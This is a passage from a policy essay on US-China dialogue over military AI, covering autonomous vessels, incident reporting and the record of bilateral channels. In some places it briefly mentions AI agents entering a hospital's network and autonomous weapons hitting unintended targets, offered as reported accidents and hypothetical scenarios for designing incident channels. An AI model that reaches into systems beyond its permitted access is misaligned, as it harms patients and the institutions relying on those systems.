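Neither government listed its defence ministry as a participant in the Geneva talks, and Bessent and He Lifeng don't command any weapons. They could put a sentence about human control into a joint statement, but they could not set rules for a captain who has four minutes to act.

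The officers who meet under the MMCA are better placed, because some of them serve at sea. In September Xi asked for regular communication between the two militaries to prevent crises, so Beijing would find it awkward to refuse the subject outright. The MMCA would suit encounters at sea, but nuclear warning systems belong in the nuclear dialogue with Russia that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen. Bessent said the leaders had a "very robust discussion" there on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but their joint declaration doesn't mention AI.

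Splitting the work this way would leave gaps, since the same software may serve a ship, a missile unit and an intelligence agency, but it would still be better than waiting for one delegation that understands all three. Civilian officials could agree on the general promise, and officers could then work out what it means for particular weapons.

### Notice, encounters and accidents

The easiest step would be to give notice of exercises with autonomous vehicles. The 2014 memorandum on major military activities already provides for inviting observers to exercises. The two militaries could also tell each other the dates and area of an exercise, and whether any uncrewed vehicles will operate without a remote pilot. If an uncrewed boat then strayed towards a foreign warship, the warship's crew would know of a possible harmless explanation. Giving notice would reveal little, because satellites and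 patrol planes can often see a large exercise anyway. The other side could verify little about the vehicles' autonomy, however, because an observer on deck cannot see what the software is doing.

Rules for encounters involving autonomous vehicles would be more useful. In 2021 Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, and the researcher Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between such vehicles, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement of 1972. The American and Chinese rules of 2014 are written for crews who can see, signal and answer the radio. International law also defines a warship as a vessel with a crew, so lawyers disagree about the status of uncrewed vessels.

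| Situation | Possible rule | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed boat approaches a crewed ship | It keeps a set distance and turns away if it loses contact with its operators | An opponent could drive it off by jamming its signals |
| A crew cannot tell whether anyone is steering a boat | A radio signal shows that it is operating by itself | The signal tells an opponent which boats to try to trick |
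| Two uncrewed vehicles meet | Both follow the ordinary collision rules and neither aims a weapon | After a crash, each side may blame the other's software |
| A vehicle breaks down at sea | Whoever finds it reports it and returns it | The finder will want to study it first |

Something like the last situation happened in 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone and returned it a few days later. Nobody was on board, which probably made the seizure less risky for Beijing. For the same reason, both militaries may take more chances with machines than with people.

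Beijing would probably object that such rules help American surveillance, as it does with the rules for crewed ships. Uncrewed missions might worry it even more, because Washington could send many of them without risking a crew. But China is also building large numbers of uncrewed vehicles and needs foreign crews not to shoot at them by mistake. The two countries would therefore benefit more evenly than they do from the rules for crewed patrols.

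The two militaries could also promise to tell each other when an autonomous weapon hits something that its operators did not mean to hit. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive calls this an "unintended engagement", and officers could adapt its definition without negotiating a general theory of human control. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, so some of the paperwork might already exist. A government would still hesitate to admit a mistake that had killed foreign sailors, and the sailors' government might not believe its account.

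Liao told VOA that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers could begin with the fast boat scenario at an MMCA meeting. Each side would write down what its captain would need to know before firing and what he should do in the time available, and then the two sides would compare answers. Neither would have to show the other any software.

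## What the cases have in common and whether such talks settle fundamental disputes

Officers could discuss the fast boat at an MMCA meeting because the meetings had resumed after a 20-month suspension. Other talks took longer to resume, and some never did. In the table, behaviour counts as changed only if outsiders could see the change.

| Talks | Subject | Mandate from the leaders | What the two sides agreed | Evidence of changed behaviour | Cause of suspension | Time to resume |
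|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories, 1994–98 | Protecting nuclear material | None known | Joint demonstrations and workshops | Better protection at Chinese civilian sites | American spying scandal | About six years |
| MMCA, since 1998 | Safety at sea and in the air | Summit of 2014, for the conduct rules | Regular meetings, later non-binding rules | Fewer risky intercepts, but the fall began before the meetings resumed | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 20 months |
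| Unofficial nuclear dialogue, 2004–19 | Nuclear policy | None | Nothing | None known | Beijing failed to host, US sponsors stopped paying | Never resumed |
| Defense Telephone Link, since 2008 | Urgent calls | Bush raised it with Hu | Voluntary procedure for calls | Routine calls only | Balloon shootdown | 14 months until the defence chiefs spoke |
| Cyber working group, 2013–14 | Hacking | None known | To meet again | None known | US charges against Chinese officers | 18 months until ministers met |
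| Cyber agreement and ministerial talks, 2015–16 | Commercial theft | Obama and Xi | No state theft to help companies | Less hacking, but the fall began in 2014 | None, replaced in 2017 | |
| Official nuclear talks, 2023 | Nuclear risks | None known | Nothing | None known | Arms sales to Taiwan | Three-way talks promised after 28 months |
| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | AI risk | Biden and Xi | Nothing | None known | Lapsed around a change of president | 28 months |
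| Lima statement, 2024 | AI and nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Humans decide on nuclear use | Outsiders cannot see it | | |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | AI risk | Trump and Xi | To keep talking and set up the channel | Too early | None so far | |

The table leaves out the understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent announced after Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two countries also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

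Presidents backed almost every text in the table. The laboratory exchanges are the main exception, and they worked because they offered Chinese institutes something useful and required them to give up very little. A presidential mandate is not enough by itself, since the Geneva talks had one. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?* reviews the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations and finds that talks made progress when leaders supported them, each side knew what the other wanted, both stood to gain, and the negotiators had real authority. In Geneva, the delegations had not agreed on what to discuss.

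### Can officials strike a bargain?

Many specialists think officials can carry out a bargain but not make one. Chinese officers in particular get no credit for departing from existing policy, according to Michael Swaine's USIP essay. Brookings describes a Chinese system in which little happens without a signal from Xi Jinping, but Xi will not negotiate until lower-level talks have produced the outline of a deal.

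The cyber agreement of September 2015 contradicts the simple version of this claim. Meng Jianzhu and his American counterparts had apparently settled most of the terms two weeks before the presidents announced them. Dai Bing had discussed the same subject in the working group two years earlier and made no progress. Unlike Dai, Meng had Xi's authority, but he also came to Washington under threat of sanctions, so the case cannot show whether the authority or the threat mattered more.

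Officials also wrote the Lima statement, without any publicly known threat, but that promise required neither country to give up much. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that officials can work out a bargain if their leader has sent them to get one, but the leader still decides what the country will give up.

Brookings suggests that the American president start such talks by sending Xi a private message that proposes an agenda, names a negotiator for each subject and sets a date for the two leaders to review the results. The message has to be private because Beijing treats public demands as a performance for American voters. The AI talks of 2026 have roughly followed this pattern, with officials working between leaders' meetings, though Washington has said a great deal about the talks in public.

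### Do talks survive only if kept apart from Taiwan and trade?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to stay technical and exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. That would probably improve the meetings, but it would not protect them from suspension. The MMCA meetings were about as technical as military talks can be, and Beijing still stopped them over Taiwan.

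Washington alone cannot keep Taiwan out of the talks, because Beijing often brings it in deliberately. Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Air & Space Forces Magazine that part of Beijing's goal is to link Taiwan to subjects that matter to Washington. When China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, its Foreign Ministry said the United States had to respect China's "core interests" and create the "necessary conditions" for dialogue (Washington Examiner, *China scraps nuclear weapons talks with US, citing arms sales to Taiwan*). China declined to follow up on the previous round, which had been the first formal one in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). The Diplomat (2022) calls cutting off talks China's long-standing response to American policy on Taiwan and cites a case from 2010.

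China may sometimes use Taiwan as a pretext for refusing talks. In November 2024, a few days after the Lima statement, China's defence minister refused to meet Lloyd Austin in Laos and cited arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American defence official told reporters that he doubted this was the real reason, since Beijing had given several over the years (Military Times, 2024). CSIS's *Don't Blink* finds that military contacts often follow the state of the wider relationship. If so, settling one dispute would not save a channel that Beijing wanted to close anyway. But the refusal in Laos does not fit that pattern well, because the presidents had just had a productive meeting.

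Trade disputes have disrupted these channels less than disputes over Taiwan have. They caused none of the interruptions in the table, and the maritime officers kept meeting during the tariff dispute of 2025. According to Global Times, the first AI exchange was part of a round of trade talks that also covered tariff cuts. But one exchange during a trade truce is weak evidence that the AI talks would survive a new trade dispute, and the truce ends on 10 January 2027.

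Crisis channels also tend to reopen late. In 2021 American and Chinese officials resumed talks on climate, trade and general diplomacy within months, but Beijing seemed reluctant to reopen the crisis lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Beijing knows that Washington wants those lines more than Beijing does. That is a reason to keep the AI dialogue inside the trade talks, which Beijing does want, even though the two subjects fit together badly.

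### What would show that the two sides learn from talks?

People on both sides defend talks that produce no agreement by saying that each government learns how the other thinks. Jeannette Chu made that argument about AI to an American audience, in the remarks Chow reported. Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, published an opinion piece making the same argument for China and quoting Sun Tzu on knowing one's enemy. According to that article, engagement yields intelligence and reveals intentions.

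The claim is hard to test. Participants usually say they learned something, but they have spent years on these meetings and want them to have been worthwhile. Better evidence would be an official who acted differently because of what he heard. The clearest case is from 2020, when private experts told the Pentagon that Beijing feared an American attack, and officials moved to reassure the Chinese. The unofficial nuclear dialogue is a more mixed example, because the Americans learned why China might build more weapons but not how many it might build.

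Governments can also draw false conclusions from such talks. Most of the American delegation at the secret Geneva meeting on hacking in December 2024 believed they had heard an indirect admission, but they may have been wrong.

Negotiators could measure this with little effort. Before a round of the AI dialogue, the American delegates would each write down how they expect their Chinese counterparts to answer five questions, such as whether an agent that entered a hospital's network without breaking anything would count as an incident. An analyst who reads Chinese documents but does not attend the talks would answer the same questions. If the delegates' predictions improved over several rounds and the analyst's did not, the meetings were probably teaching the delegates something they could not get from reading. Officials might still guard their answers, but it would also be useful to know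 if the delegates consistently failed to predict them.

This kind of learning does not require trust. Brookings argues that American and Chinese leaders have never trusted each other in the modern era, but have made progress when they were confident they understood the other side's aims and limits.

### Does Beijing use talks to gain time or concessions?

Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute in Washington gives the harshest version of the sceptics' case in *Diplomacy as Theater*. He thinks Beijing raises tension and then offers to help ease it in return for concessions. He calls hotlines and dialogues "bait" and says Chinese generals refused to pick up the phone in 1999 and 2001. Beijing did go silent in 2001, but the military line did not open until 2008. The call Beijing refused in 2023 would have been a better example.

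Others make more limited charges. According to Domino Theory, Chris McGuire thinks Beijing sees the American wish for AI talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up in AI. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Xi wants a stable period so he can keep "buying time" and strengthen China. Gallagher, a Republican congressman, and Pottinger, an official in the first Trump administration, argued that Joe Biden's policy of managing competition put process ahead of results.

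The sceptics can point to broken promises. China agreed in 2020 to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services than it had in 2017, but did not. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said China would not militarise its outposts in the South China Sea. American analysts now often cite this as a pledge he broke. The promise on commercial hacking, made on the same visit, also supports the sceptics in one respect, because Washington put off sanctions to get it and was accusing China of renewed theft three years later.

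The evidence that China wins concessions in return for talks is weaker than the sceptics suggest. In 2023 Beijing wanted the US to lift sanctions on China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, reduce patrols near the Chinese coast and stop selling arms to Taiwan before it would resume military talks (Inquirer's *The China-US military chill*). The talks resumed although the patrols and arms sales continued. The sanctions stopped being an obstacle only because China replaced Li. A sceptic could answer that Beijing got a summit in California instead, but that is a small concession.

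Talks gain time for one side only if the other side waits, and Washington mostly has not. It restricted chips before and after the Geneva talks, and again three days before the Shenzhen summit. Gewirtz's point would become much more serious if American officials held back a measure to protect the AI dialogue. McGuire accepts talks but opposes making concessions to get them, so he proposes holding a narrow dialogue while tightening the chip controls.

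The first Trump administration dismantled most of the about 100 active channels that the United States and China had under Barack Obama. These covered subjects from nuclear weapons to disability rights, and in many of the senior meetings officials read out familiar positions. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, the two governments had almost no official channels left and blamed each other, whereas in 2014 they had worked together against Ebola. Brookings treats this as a harmful result of cutting contact. The comparison is not quite fair, since Ebola broke out in West Africa and neither government had to defend itself over it. Still, nothing suggests that cutting contact improved Beijing's behaviour.

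### Does Washington want safety so that it can compete without risk?

According to Swaine's USIP essay, Chinese analysts believe that Washington wants guardrails so that it can continue or step up its provocations without starting a war. Beijing therefore prefers to talk about preventing crises, by which it means changing American policies. American officials in turn suspect that Beijing wants to use such talks to push them into changes they cannot accept.

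The same argument now applies to AI. According to Asia Times, a Chinese commentator surnamed Chen says that Washington is using the talks to promote global rules that would hold other countries back permanently, while refusing to compromise on technology. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a more technologically advanced country because they remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and fear being locked into second place. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese military writers have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

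Some American advice fits the suspicion well. McGuire wants a larger lead in AI partly so that Washington can write the regulations it prefers and push China to adopt them. Chen predicted that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious after the congressional elections in early November, and the new chip restrictions followed on the 16th. But Washington had been tightening those restrictions since 2022, so the timing is weak evidence.

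The strongest reply to Chen is that the known accidents have involved American AI agents, so an incident channel would first require the US government to admit embarrassing failures to China, and Chinese hospitals would benefit from the warning. The Lima promise also binds both militaries. Rules can favour the stronger side and still leave the weaker one better off than no rules, which is presumably why China signed the rules on encounters at sea.

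That reply doesn't remove the underlying complaint, because the United States does intend to keep competing. Bessent said in his November speech that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times). Swaine proposes replacing both crisis prevention and crisis management with civilian-led talks on "reassurance and conflict avoidance", an idea private experts would test first. This would let Beijing raise American policies without Washington having to accept blame for them. The new name would help with the first meeting, but the two sides would soon have to discuss their dispute over the surveillance flights.

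### Disputes over facts, procedure and interests

How much the talks have settled has varied widely with the kind of dispute. Some disputes are about facts, such as who caused a collision. Others are about procedure, such as how to place a call, or about interests, such as whether American planes should fly near China at all.

Talks have often cleared up factual disagreements that involved no blame. The nuclear specialists worked out what each side meant by "deterrence", and the laboratory scientists compared ways to guard nuclear material. Talks have usually failed to settle facts that determine who is to blame. The diplomats ended the 2001 crisis with a letter that did not settle who had caused the collision, and Beijing has never publicly accepted the American account of Volt Typhoon.

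Officials have done best on procedure. They have agreed on signals at sea, a form for requesting crisis calls and guidelines for cybercrime investigations. These agreements are easy to sign because they let each government keep its position on the larger question and most are voluntary, but either government can easily ignore them in a crisis.

No sub-leader channel in the table has settled a fundamental dispute over interests. The disputes over Taiwan, surveillance flights, no first use of nuclear weapons and chip controls are unchanged or worse. Commercial hacking is the closest to an exception. Beijing accepted a distinction there that it had previously rejected, but it did so under outside pressure and gave up something of limited value. Its pledge on the South China Sea outposts did not last. The outposts mattered more to Beijing, and no comparable threat of sanctions backed the pledge.

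This is a reason to expect less from talks, though not to abandon them. Brookings lists resolving disputes as only one of four purposes of negotiation, after explaining concerns, lowering the risk of war and cooperating on shared problems. It says few disputes are currently ready to be resolved. American and Soviet naval officers had good reasons to agree on how their ships should pass each other, even though they never settled the Cold War.

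Officials can also easily mistake a substantive dispute for a procedural one. For example, whether the definition of an AI incident includes stolen models or failed tests affects each side's spies and companies. Officials who treat the definition as only a matter of drafting will not understand why it takes so long to agree on.

### How AI differs from ships and missiles

The naval officers at an MMCA meeting work for the navies whose ships nearly collided, but the knowledge needed for AI talks is mostly inside private companies. To get it, governments would depend on the domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo described to VOA. Hacking raised a milder form of this problem. The best figures on Chinese intrusions also came from a private company, but it was a security company investigating the damage, while an AI company may have caused the harm it has to report.

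AI is also hard to count. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, points out that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and that a research programme obeying a treaty would look the same from outside as one breaking it. The paper concludes that the United States should talk but sign nothing. These problems are a good argument against a treaty limiting AI development, but a much weaker one against a promise to report accidents, which does not require anyone to count models.

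Negotiations are also slow compared with AI development. The first bilateral rules of conduct came 16 years after the MMCA, and the Lima statement took more than a year to write. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. If officials spent a year negotiating a rule for an ability that only American models had, Chinese models would probably have it before anyone signed, and the rule might no longer suit either side. A text that sets a process, such as a meeting every three months to revise the list of reportable incidents, would stay useful longer than one that names particular abilities.

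The hardest difference to deal with between an AI accident and an aircraft collision is that an AI accident can look like an attack. In 2001 both governments knew within hours which two aircraft had collided, though they disagreed about whose fault it was. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, officials may not know which country it came from, whether anyone sent it or whether its records are genuine. The talks with China have done worst on this kind of question, where a disputed fact decides who is to blame. After a collision, the two sides could at least agree on procedure while they argued about the cause. With AI, the procedure has to include a way of finding out what happened, and the two governments would need to agree on it before the first serious accident, because afterwards either might have something to hide.
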